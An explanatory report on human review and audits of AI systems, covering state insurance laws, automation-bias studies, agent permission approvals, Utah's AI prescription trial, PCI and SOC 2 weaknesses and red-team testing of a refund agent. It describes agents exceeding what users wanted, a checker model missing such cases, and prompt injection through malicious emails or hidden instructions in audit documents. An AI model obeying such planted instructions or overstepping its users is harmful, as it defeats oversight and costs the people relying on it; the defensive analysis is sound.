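Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that August filing, the two sides proposed October 29 as the date for the patients to request class-action status. The court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

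### Do the new laws regulate the review?

When Cigna was using PxDx, California already allowed only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. That rule didn't prevent the dispute over whether a clinician had made the decision.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, is more specific. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, their medical history. Any AI the insurer uses in the process must also use information about the individual patient, not only data about groups. State regulators may inspect the software and impose penalties, and a willful violation is a crime.

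SB 1120 doesn't stop software from approving care, so an insurer can build an agent that approves the easy requests and sends every possible denial to a clinician, along with the relevant records. This design is sensible because a mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial may leave a patient without treatment.

RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that seven more states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares several of them, and the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has some of the strongest wording on the reviewer's judgment. The table shows how much the requirements differ.

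| State | Timing | What the reviewer must do | What the regulator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2025 | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Whatever an inspection of the software reveals |
| Washington | In force since June 2026 | Much the same as in California | The percentage of denials that AI aided |
| Arizona | In force since July 2026 | Review each denial individually, with independent medical judgment | The law adds no reporting |
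| Iowa | In force since July 2026 | Make the final decision, because AI can't be the sole basis for a denial | The law adds no reporting on AI |
| Maryland | Passed in 2025, extended in June 2026 | Keep AI from replacing clinical judgment | Quarterly figures on denials and whether AI was used |

Iowa's wording is the easiest to satisfy with just a signature. If a doctor glances at the AI's recommendation and agrees, the insurer can argue that the AI wasn't the "sole" basis for the denial. An Oklahoma proposal would be no stricter, since PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* describes it as requiring human review but not necessarily independent judgment.

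On paper, California, Washington and Arizona regulate the quality of the review. A Cigna doctor who signed a batch of 50 denials in 10 seconds without opening a file would fail the Arizona test, because nobody could review each case individually in that time. But none of the three states sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. An insurer that gives each doctor 400 cases a day would break the law only if somebody showed that the doctors weren't really considering them.

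Maryland's approach may therefore catch more. Its insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase in denials, which would be visible even if a doctor had signed every one. Washington's figure is less informative, since an insurer's doctors could be reviewing denials carefully even if AI aided 90% of them. It would be more useful to know how long doctors spend on each case, how often they reject the AI's recommendation, and how many denials are overturned on appeal.

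These laws also have limited reach. States generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, and KFF Health News reports that a December 2025 federal executive order is meant to preempt most state AI laws.

### Doctors who read the output and still miss the error

A doctor with enough time may still accept bad advice from a machine, a tendency called automation bias. Qazi and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases to diagnose, with advice from GPT-4o that they were free to ignore. One group received sound advice on all six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors on three.

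The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those cases. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so training alone evidently doesn't remove the problem. Real mistakes may be rarer or less convincing than planted ones, but a doctor in a busy clinic has more distractions.

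Biro and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary sign-off in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit them before sending. Four drafts contained planted errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor addressed all four. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits. The study is small, but it measures what an insurer or hospital would want to know, which is how many errors reviewers catch. These reviewers caught roughly 30%.

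Experience helps reviewers catch a machine's errors, but even experienced reviewers miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. State laws that require a licensed reviewer are therefore useful, but a license doesn't make the reviewer independent of the machine.

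An explanation from the AI doesn't necessarily help either. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 clinicians with a conventional model, not a language model. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from 73%. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model didn't significantly reduce this loss.

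### Clicking "approve" on an agent's requests

Reviewing an agent's actions is harder still because the requests arrive while the reviewer is working on something else. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks for permission before it edits a file or runs a command that could change something. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests.

That approval rate doesn't prove the reviewers were careless. If 95% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 95%. Judging the reviewers requires knowing how many of the harmful requests they approved, which the rate doesn't show. But someone who has approved 13 requests for every one they rejected will probably read the next request less closely than the first.

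Many users stop reading requests altogether. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In the OCC's terms for banks, they seem to have moved from being a human in the loop to being a human on the loop. This may be reasonable for code that they can restore to an earlier version, but a bank can't count on reversing an instant payment.

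Anthropic responded by offering a mode in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. The checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. That is a fairly high rate for anything that guards important systems, though it compares well with the miss rate of the doctors who reviewed the drafts. Repetitive work also doesn't make the checker less accurate, but a clever attack may fool both models.

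### What 1,000 reviews a day can catch

Suppose a hospital's agent produces 1,000 drafts a day and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. The table compares reviewers who catch 30% of the errors with reviewers who catch 80%.

| Share of errors caught | Caught per day | Missed per day | Staff time at 30 seconds per draft | Staff time at 5 minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 14 | 8.3 hours | 83 hours |
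| 80% | 16 | 4 | 8.3 hours | 83 hours |

All four combinations would satisfy a rule that requires a person to approve every draft. Probably no reviewer can catch 80% in 30 seconds when the task requires reading a patient's record, so the hospital's more realistic choice is between a quick look that catches 30% and a careful one that catches 80%.

The careful review takes 75 more hours a day and catches 10 more errors, or 7.5 hours per extra error. If reviewers cost $100 an hour, each extra error caught costs $750. That is worth spending to catch a double dose of apixaban, but far too much for a typing mistake in a parking reminder.

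The hospital can do better by reviewing selectively. Suppose a simple check, such as whether a draft mentions a changed dose, picks out 200 drafts that contain 15 of the 20 errors. Careful review of the 200 takes about 17 hours and catches 12 errors. That is twice as many as the quick look at all 1,000 drafts catches, in about twice the time. But the other 800 drafts go out unread with five errors in them, and a regulator who insists on sign-off for every draft wouldn't allow that.

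Improving an agent can make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, only one draft in 500 is wrong, and people often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading is a different task from searching an image, but a reviewer who hasn't found an error for a week will probably read fewer drafts carefully.

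The catch rate is the most important number in the table, and most firms don't know theirs. They can measure it by adding drafts with known errors to the queue, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, the hospital knows the rate is around 30%. The test is cheap, although someone has to remove the planted drafts before they reach a patient.

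### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do more harm than having no rule. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by software, while others require that a person be able to override the software or that the person's involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that they all depend on people noticing when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

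He argues that such policies cause two further problems. They make a flawed system look acceptable, because an agency can answer any complaint about the software by pointing to the person who checks it. They also let the agency and the vendor blame the caseworker who approves a terrible recommendation from the software. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

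Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and the evidence. By the same standard, a hospital would have to test whether its doctors catch the agent's mistakes before claiming that they will.

Cigna's defense illustrates Green's point, because the company cited its doctors' involvement as proof that it had complied. The doctors' names were on the letters, although the company had decided how many cases to send them. But the case also counts somewhat against Green, since Drozd did not treat a doctor's signature as proof of compliance. Both the insurance plans and California law required a doctor or other clinician to make the decision, and that requirement also gave patients grounds to sue.

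In some settings, reviewers do catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software gave child welfare hotline staff a risk score for each report, and for a time a fault made it display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The staff had other information, including the caller's account and the family's records, and they could depart from the score, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval.

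A Swedish breast screening trial with about 106,000 women tested the use of software to allocate radiologists' time. The software rated each scan for risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest scans while one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists in the AI group detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The radiologists looked at the scan itself, so they could find a tumor that the software had missed.

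According to former employees, Cigna's doctors had none of these advantages. They had about a second per claim and no patient file, and the company sent them monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared. Green is probably right about oversight rules that don't mention working conditions. His argument is weaker against a rule that guarantees the reviewer time, separate information and the authority to refuse. Such a rule would be expensive, and few legislatures have tried to write one.

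### Article 14 and the delay

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI in uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, which include credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

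The rules therefore explicitly cover authority and the ability to refuse, but not time. Even so, an overseer with 1.2 seconds per case would hardly have the necessary support. The provision on automation bias may achieve little by itself, since the doctors in the Pakistani experiment had learned to evaluate AI critically and still followed bad advice.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. How strictly regulators will interpret "effectively" will remain unclear until the duties apply.

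### Utah's prescription trial

Most sign-off rules make review permanent. The PCI Security Standards Council, for instance, wants a person involved whenever AI writes payment software, however well the AI has performed so far. Utah is trying a different approach with prescriptions. In January 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) used its power to relax state rules for AI experiments and signed a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic. Doctronic's AI asks patients about their health and can renew their existing prescriptions.

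The trial covers about 190 common drugs, including those for blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid conditions. The AI can only renew drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), physicians review the first 250 AI prescriptions in each drug class. Review then decreases in stages if the results are good. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* describes the eventual arrangement as renewal without a clinician involved in real time.

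This addresses part of Green's complaint, because Doctronic has to produce evidence before the AI works by itself. Physicians also spend their time on the early cases, when the least is known about the AI. But even if all 250 renewals were correct, the error rate could still be about 1.2%, or 120 wrong renewals in 10,000, by the rule used earlier for the bank's invoices.

That calculation assumes that the reviewing physicians catch every error. If 2% of renewals are wrong, a batch of 250 contains about five errors. Physicians who catch 80% of errors have less than a 2% chance of finding none. If they catch only 30%, as the doctors reviewing drafts did, that chance rises to about 22%, and the AI could graduate with a clean record despite its errors. Utah could reduce this risk by having some physicians decide on renewals before they see the AI's recommendation.

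The evidence so far is limited. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, based on 500 urgent care cases. Urgent care patients typically have a new complaint, such as a sore throat. Renewing a blood pressure drug requires noticing different things, such as a kidney problem that has developed since the last appointment. It is unclear how often the physicians in the trial have disagreed with the AI about a renewal.

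The Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the trial's immediate suspension, according to *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (Cabrera, 2026). In an April letter, the board complained about how late it had learned of the agreement (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which defended the trial the next day. Doctors have a financial interest in renewals that require a doctor, but they also see the patients whose renewals only seemed routine.

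Part of the dispute is about information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether to make the trial conditional on access to the patient's health record. It compares the benefits of access with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription, which is often incomplete too. The comparison is fair, but missing information limits the reviewers as well as the AI. If the AI relies on what patients report and a physician checks its decision against the same answers, neither will learn about a kidney test that the patient forgot to mention.

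The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors remained wary and that the Food and Drug Administration had signaled it didn't plan to intervene. Utah will become stricter with insurers in January 2027, when its law will start requiring anyone who refuses to authorize care on medical grounds to use independent medical judgment. The state's agreement with Doctronic expires the same month unless it is extended, so officials will soon have to decide whether the AI's record is good enough to continue with less review.

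## Audits and certificates: whether passing them means being secure

Utah can judge Doctronic's AI by the prescription renewals it has written. A shop that buys an agent from a vendor usually has less evidence. It may receive a completed questionnaire, a scan certificate or an auditor's report, and these mostly describe the vendor's computers and procedures. Companies have passed such checks and lost data soon afterwards. Assessors certified the retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and thieves broke in that November and took 40 million card numbers.

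### Four kinds of check

In a questionnaire, a firm answers questions about itself. In an automated scan, software probes the firm's systems from the internet. In an on-site assessment, a trained assessor inspects settings and records and interviews staff. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on whether a service company's controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

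The table applies each check to the refund agent and the company that runs it.

| Check | Who does it | What it can reveal | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The company's own staff | Whether the company claims to limit the agent's access | Whether the claim is true |
| Automated scan | A scanning vendor's software | Outdated software or an exposed database on the agent's server | What the agent has permission to do |
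| On-site assessment | An outside assessor | Who can change the refund limit, and whether the payment tool enforces it | A change made the following week |
| SOC 2 Type II report | An accounting firm | Whether staff approved changes to the agent over several months | Prompt injection, if the company listed no control against it |

The company being examined pays for all four. Its customers bear much of the risk if a SOC 2 report is wrong, but they usually don't choose the auditor or see the auditor's working papers.

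A scan can't make up for a carelessly answered questionnaire, because the two cover mostly different things. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) sorted the 340 questions in the longest card-security questionnaire for merchants. It found that 271 concerned company policies or features of the merchant's software that no outsider could check automatically. A scanner could verify only 31 of the rest. The paper also found no direct legal penalty for untruthful answers, although a card brand might fine the merchant after a breach.

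Auditors who test a control over several months usually examine a sample. Suppose a vendor changed its agent 1,000 times during the year and skipped the required approval for 50 changes. An auditor who picks 25 changes at random has about a 28% chance of seeing none of the unapproved ones.

### Six scanners and a deliberately flawed shop

To find out how strict the scans were, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered scans from six companies, four of them approved by the PCI Security Standards Council. After each scan they fixed only what the company demanded, then had the shop scanned again until it passed.

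| Scanner | Price in 2019 | Approved by the Council | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

All six scanners certified the shop while it was still sending login details over an unencrypted connection. All six also detected that its database accepted connections from the internet, but four let the shop pass anyway. Scanners 1 and 4 gave identical results because they used the same scanning system, though they charged very different prices.

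None of the scanners detected the SQL injection flaws in the two login forms. Scanner 2 falsely reported such a flaw in the shop's currency menu. Rahaman and colleagues had to rewrite harmless code to clear that report, and the shop then passed with both real flaws in place.

Six scanners are too few to rank the industry. Injection flaws are also hard to find from outside, and four general web scanners did little better when the researchers tried them on the flaws the PCI scanners had missed. But this difficulty doesn't explain why companies certified a shop after detecting a serious flaw. A scanning company has a commercial reason to be lenient, since a merchant who keeps failing may switch to a competitor. The Council can discourage leniency by warning scanning companies or removing them from its approved list, and it told the researchers that it routinely does both.

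Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 live sites that took card payments, using 17 tests that wouldn't disrupt them. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. The most common flaw, on 63% of the sites, was loading external scripts without checking whether anyone had altered them, and 5% exposed a database port to the internet. The researchers assumed that the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but couldn't confirm this. Some merchants may never have sent their bank a proper report.

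PCI DSS has since addressed the script problem. Version 4.0, from 2022, requires merchants to authorize the scripts on their payment pages and check them for tampering. This became mandatory on March 31, 2025, but it is one of the two requirements that the Council had dropped from the short questionnaire two months earlier. The Council also passed the study to the companies that host the test sites for approving scanners. It is unclear how well today's scanners would do on the flawed shop.

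A customer would still learn little about an agent from a better scanner. The scanner might find an exposed database on the agent's server, but it wouldn't test whether hidden instructions in a complaint email could change where the agent sends money.

### 148 problems that full compliance would leave

A firm can also follow a standard exactly and still be exposed because the standard has gaps. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for such gaps in three US standards. At least three of the six researchers read each standard line by line and kept only the concerns they all agreed on.

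| Standard | Controls | Security concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Tax agency rules for protecting tax data | 309 | 81 |
| PCI DSS, version 3.2 | 851 | 46 |
| Electric grid standard for managing system security | 79 | 21 |

Four compliance experts then reviewed 49 of the 148 concerns, favoring the serious ones. They confirmed 36, considered 10 plausible and rejected three. All four had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, which supports the decision to read the standards so literally.

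One concern about PCI DSS was that it set no deadline for fixing weaknesses found in a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. An assessor told researchers that companies often put off the repairs, then assign one or two people to them for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Version 4.0 still sets no fixed deadline, but it requires companies to make repairs according to their own ranking of the risk and then test again.

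A smaller flaw gave companies a reason not to install automated monitoring. Assessors made certain extra checks only if a company had it, so a company without it had fewer ways to fail. The expert on the grid standard described a more serious version of this problem. If power companies look for weaknesses beyond what the standard requires and find some, the regulator can fine them even if they report the weaknesses themselves.

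The 148 problems are flaws in the text of the standards, not break-ins. Stevens and colleagues assumed that a firm did only what the standard required, but many do more. New York City's experts on tax data, for example, rejected one concern because the city already encrypted entire tax records. In a follow-up, *Above and Beyond* (2022), Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues studied how organizations add security measures to fill gaps in mandatory programs. A standard with gaps can therefore still be a useful minimum, as long as the firm doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of security.

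The Council adopted one of the recommendations while drafting version 4. Stevens and colleagues understood that PCI DSS would apply to a company's entire network, not only the part that holds card data. The published standard doesn't go that far, because a shop can still narrow its assessment by isolating the systems that handle cards.

### The allegations against Delve

Those two studies concern checks that somebody carried out, but in March 2026 an anonymous group accused the startup Delve of selling the results without the checks. Delve sells software that collects evidence for SOC 2 and other audits, and it promised customers compliance in days. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company produced fake evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions and used audit firms that approved reports without proper testing.

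WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* gives the group's main figures, which came from a leaked spreadsheet. Reportedly, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, and all 259 Type II reports had the same conclusion, typing error and nonsense test data. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and presents the allegations as established fact, though they remain unproven.

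Delve denies the accusations. It says that it isn't an auditor and has "never signed an audit report", according to Infinity Compliance, and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the reports. It attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, Inc. reports. On April 3 its founders called the claims a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabrications and data taken out of context, according to The Tech (2026). They also said that a malicious actor had bought Delve's service under false pretenses and taken internal data.

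Identical wording is weak evidence by itself, because auditors use standard language for their opinions. The nonsense letters could be placeholders in a draft. The more serious allegation is that someone wrote the conclusions before customers had supplied any evidence, and that auditors then signed them. To settle it, someone would have to compare the signed reports with the auditors' working papers and see whether anyone tested the controls.

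Delve has offered customers free new audits, and TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that the company removed some audit firms from its network. Neither step is an admission. Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it in April. At least one lawsuit names Delve as a defendant, but as of early December 2026 there was no clear sign that a court or regulator had ruled on the allegations.

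If the allegations against Delve are true, many of its customers may have been misled too. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may still be liable.

The accounting profession has responded without judging Delve. The Journal of Accountancy explained that SOC 2 audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests don't meet professional standards. According to CertPro, the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of how accounting firms review each other's SOC 2 work, starting June 1. That should help, but with a delay, because a new audit firm's first such review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrolls. By then, according to Lema AI, the firm could have issued hundreds of reports without another accountant examining one.

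### LiteLLM and the altered scanner

LiteLLM, reportedly one of Delve's customers, was attacked the same month. It is an open-source library that lets software use models from many companies through one interface. An agent built on the library may send every prompt through it, along with the keys that give access to the models.

Strike Graph, a compliance vendor, traces the attack to Trivy, a free tool that developers use to check their software for weaknesses. Attackers stole credentials from Trivy's maintainers and altered the tool on March 19. The compromise spread to LiteLLM and from there to Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies. Mercor confirmed the breach, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

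LiteLLM's certification did not cause the attack. The attackers came in through Trivy, another organization's tool, which a company with a genuine SOC 2 report could also have been running. A careful auditor might have asked whether outside tools could reach the credentials LiteLLM used to publish new versions, but would have had little chance of spotting malicious code just added to Trivy.

ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reports that one lawsuit against Mercor by people affected also names Delve, the certifier, and the company behind LiteLLM. To show that Delve contributed to the harm, the plaintiffs would presumably need evidence that a proper audit would have led to changes that prevented or reduced it, or that somebody skipped a useful precaution because they relied on the certificate.

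LiteLLM has since turned to Vanta, another compliance company, to renew its certifications, and LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* offers customers a new report. A shop whose agent uses the library should read the report, but should also find out how quickly the shop could return to an older version of the library and what a thief could do with the agent's keys.

### Evidence that requirements reduce harm

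Breaches that happen get more attention than breaches that a requirement prevented, so cases like Target's can't show whether requirements work on average. A few studies have tried to measure their average effect.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared changes in identity theft from 2002 to 2009 across US states, which passed such laws at different times. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. This design is fairly strong because a national trend, such as better bank software, would affect all the states. But the data came from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, and most victims never complain. The laws may also have prompted more victims to complain, in which case the true reduction was larger than estimated.

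Tokenization appears to have a larger effect. Visa reported in 2022 that the fraud rate for online payments was 28% lower with its tokens than with ordinary card numbers. Tokens plausibly reduce fraud, because a thief can do less with a stolen one. But Visa sells the service, and the merchants that adopted tokens may already have had better fraud departments. The British government claims that organizations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials program make 92% fewer insurance claims. Firms that volunteer for a security program are probably more careful than others, so some of that difference would exist without the program.

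Two studies of American healthcare suggest that the motive for a security measure affects how well it works. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found fewer security failures at organizations that invested before anything had gone wrong, but the benefit was smaller when the investment came with outside pressure. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches, and found that security spending was less effective at hospitals it classified as symbolic adopters. The study based this classification on traits such as a hospital's size and age, and did not observe how staff used the security tools.

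Verizon, which investigates data breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the companies it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant with PCI DSS when it was breached. This is weaker support for the standard than it sounds, because investigators search hardest for failures after a breach, and a company with hundreds of requirements to meet will usually have missed one. A fair comparison would examine companies that weren't breached just as thoroughly.

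Breach reports can also hide an improvement in security. Suppose ten of 100 hospitals suffer a breach each year and half of those notice, so the public hears of five. A new rule then requires better logs, and the next year eight hospitals suffer a breach and seven of them notice. Reported breaches have risen by 40% even though actual breaches have fallen by 20%.

Fraud can also move to transactions that a security measure doesn't protect. In October 2015, the card networks made US merchants without chip readers liable for counterfeit card fraud. In-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, according to Federal Reserve estimates. The chips probably reduced counterfeiting, but measuring only in-person fraud would overstate the benefit to the public.

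These studies suggest that security requirements can reduce harm. The evidence is much stronger for measures that change what a thief can do or what a firm must disclose than for passing an audit by itself.

### When the assessor uses AI

Assessors have begun to use AI in the audits themselves. In March 2025 the PCI Security Standards Council published guidelines that allow AI to review documents, prepare working papers, help with remote interviews and draft final reports. Assessors must remain responsible for every finding, because the Council considers AI a tool and not an assessor. They should tell clients how they will use AI, get their consent, protect their data and check that the system works.

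Software that reads every record could improve on sampling. A person might check the approval records for 25 of the 1,000 changes to the vendor's agent, while software could check all of them and would probably find the 50 without approval. But a person still has to check the software's report. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed most of the planted errors, and an assessor reviewing a polished 80-page draft may do no better.

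The audited company also supplies most of the documents that the assessor's AI reads. A dishonest company could hide an instruction in one of them telling the AI to record a control as effective. An assessor can guard against this by testing the most important controls directly.

AICPA's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* warns of a related risk in SOC 2 audits. Auditors may rely too much on information from a compliance tool without testing whether the tool works and whether its information is complete. For example, a tool might report that everyone uses two-step login because it never received the list of contractors.

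### Testing the agent after every change

A yearly assessment suits a system that changes slowly. If a vendor updates its agent every two weeks, customers will use about 26 versions in a year, but an assessor who visits for one day will test only one version.

A better approach is to attack the agent after every change to its model, instructions, tools or permissions. For example, the vendor of the refund agent could send each new version 300 malicious emails in a test copy of the shop, then count how often the model requests a forbidden payment and how often the payment tool allows one.

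| Version | Malicious emails | Forbidden payments the model requested | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 300 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| April, after a model update | 300 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| May, after a payment software update | 300 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In April the new model was much easier to fool, but the payment tool stopped every request. The tool's failure in May is the more urgent problem, though the model did well that month. An assessor who visited in March would have seen neither problem, and a test that counted only the money lost would not have detected that the model had become easier to fool in April.

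As with the bank's test invoices, a clean result doesn't rule out rare failures. If an attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, 300 attempts have only a 45% chance of producing even one success, and a criminal can send thousands of emails. The test attacks also have to change, because a vendor can train its model to resist a fixed set. The Council has the same problem with scanning companies, and told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps updating its test sites for this reason. A customer or independent tester should therefore choose some of the attacks and keep them secret until the test.

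Records of blocked actions add evidence from real use. If the payment tool blocked 40 refunds last month, the shop can check which were attacks, which were the agent's mistakes and which were legitimate refunds. A month with no blocked refunds may mean that nobody attacked or that the tool's refund limit stopped working, so the shop still has to test it now and then with a forbidden refund.

Such records leave out the bad payments that nobody blocked. To find those, the shop has to compare the refunds on its bank statement with its orders, without relying on the agent's report of what it did. The shop should also keep the log where neither the agent nor the vendor can edit it, and record which version of the agent took each action.

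Customers could easily make this evidence less reliable by punishing vendors for bad results. If a shop cancels the contract whenever a test finds a weakness, the vendor will choose easier tests, much as fines can discourage power companies from looking for weaknesses in their own systems. The contract could instead require the vendor to report a successful attack within a few days, fix the weakness and repeat the test, with penalties only for hiding a failure or leaving it unrepaired.

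A yearly assessor would still have work to do, because attack tests don't show that a former employee can raise the refund limit or that the alarm goes to an inbox nobody reads. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises customers to examine a SOC 2 report's scope, testing and findings before relying on it. KPMG sells audits, but the advice takes little effort to follow. For the refund agent, a customer could first check whether the report covers the payment tool.

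## What agents firms run, and how much regulation explains

Firms may restrict agents because of assurance requirements, or because agents make expensive mistakes and are hard to connect to old software. A shop, for example, would probably cap what its refund agent can pay even if no assessor asked, because wrong refunds cost money. An assessor would also approve of the cap, so one can't tell from the cap alone whether regulation played a part. Surveys of the agents firms run give some support to both explanations, but more to the second when it comes to limits on autonomy.

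### Ten steps or fewer

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. The main survey results in their paper, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), cover the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Many came from finance, technology and corporate services.

Most of these agents worked in short runs. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

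In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage, but not over their order. The one agent that explored freely did so in a sandbox, where software tested its changes before they reached live systems.

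Among 31 respondents, 74% relied on experts, operators or users to judge the agent's output, 52% used another model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules, with some combining methods. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. That would trouble a bank examiner, particularly because people readily approve what an agent proposes.

Reliability was the main obstacle. When practitioners were asked for their top priority, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The interviewed teams said they limited the number of steps their agents took because problems were complex, plans varied between runs and long runs were slow, all of which would apply without regulation.

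The survey may understate the influence of regulation, though. Its respondents build agents, and compliance officers at the same firms might have ranked the priorities differently. The survey would also count work on accuracy as technical performance, even if a developer did it because a wrong rejection letter would break lending law. In five of the 20 case studies, the agent had to fit into older systems with existing security and compliance requirements, which restricted what it could do or where the firm could use it.

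Executives give similar answers. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) describes a survey of 500 senior executives by CrewAI, which sells software for building agents. The executives' main concerns were security, integration and reliability.

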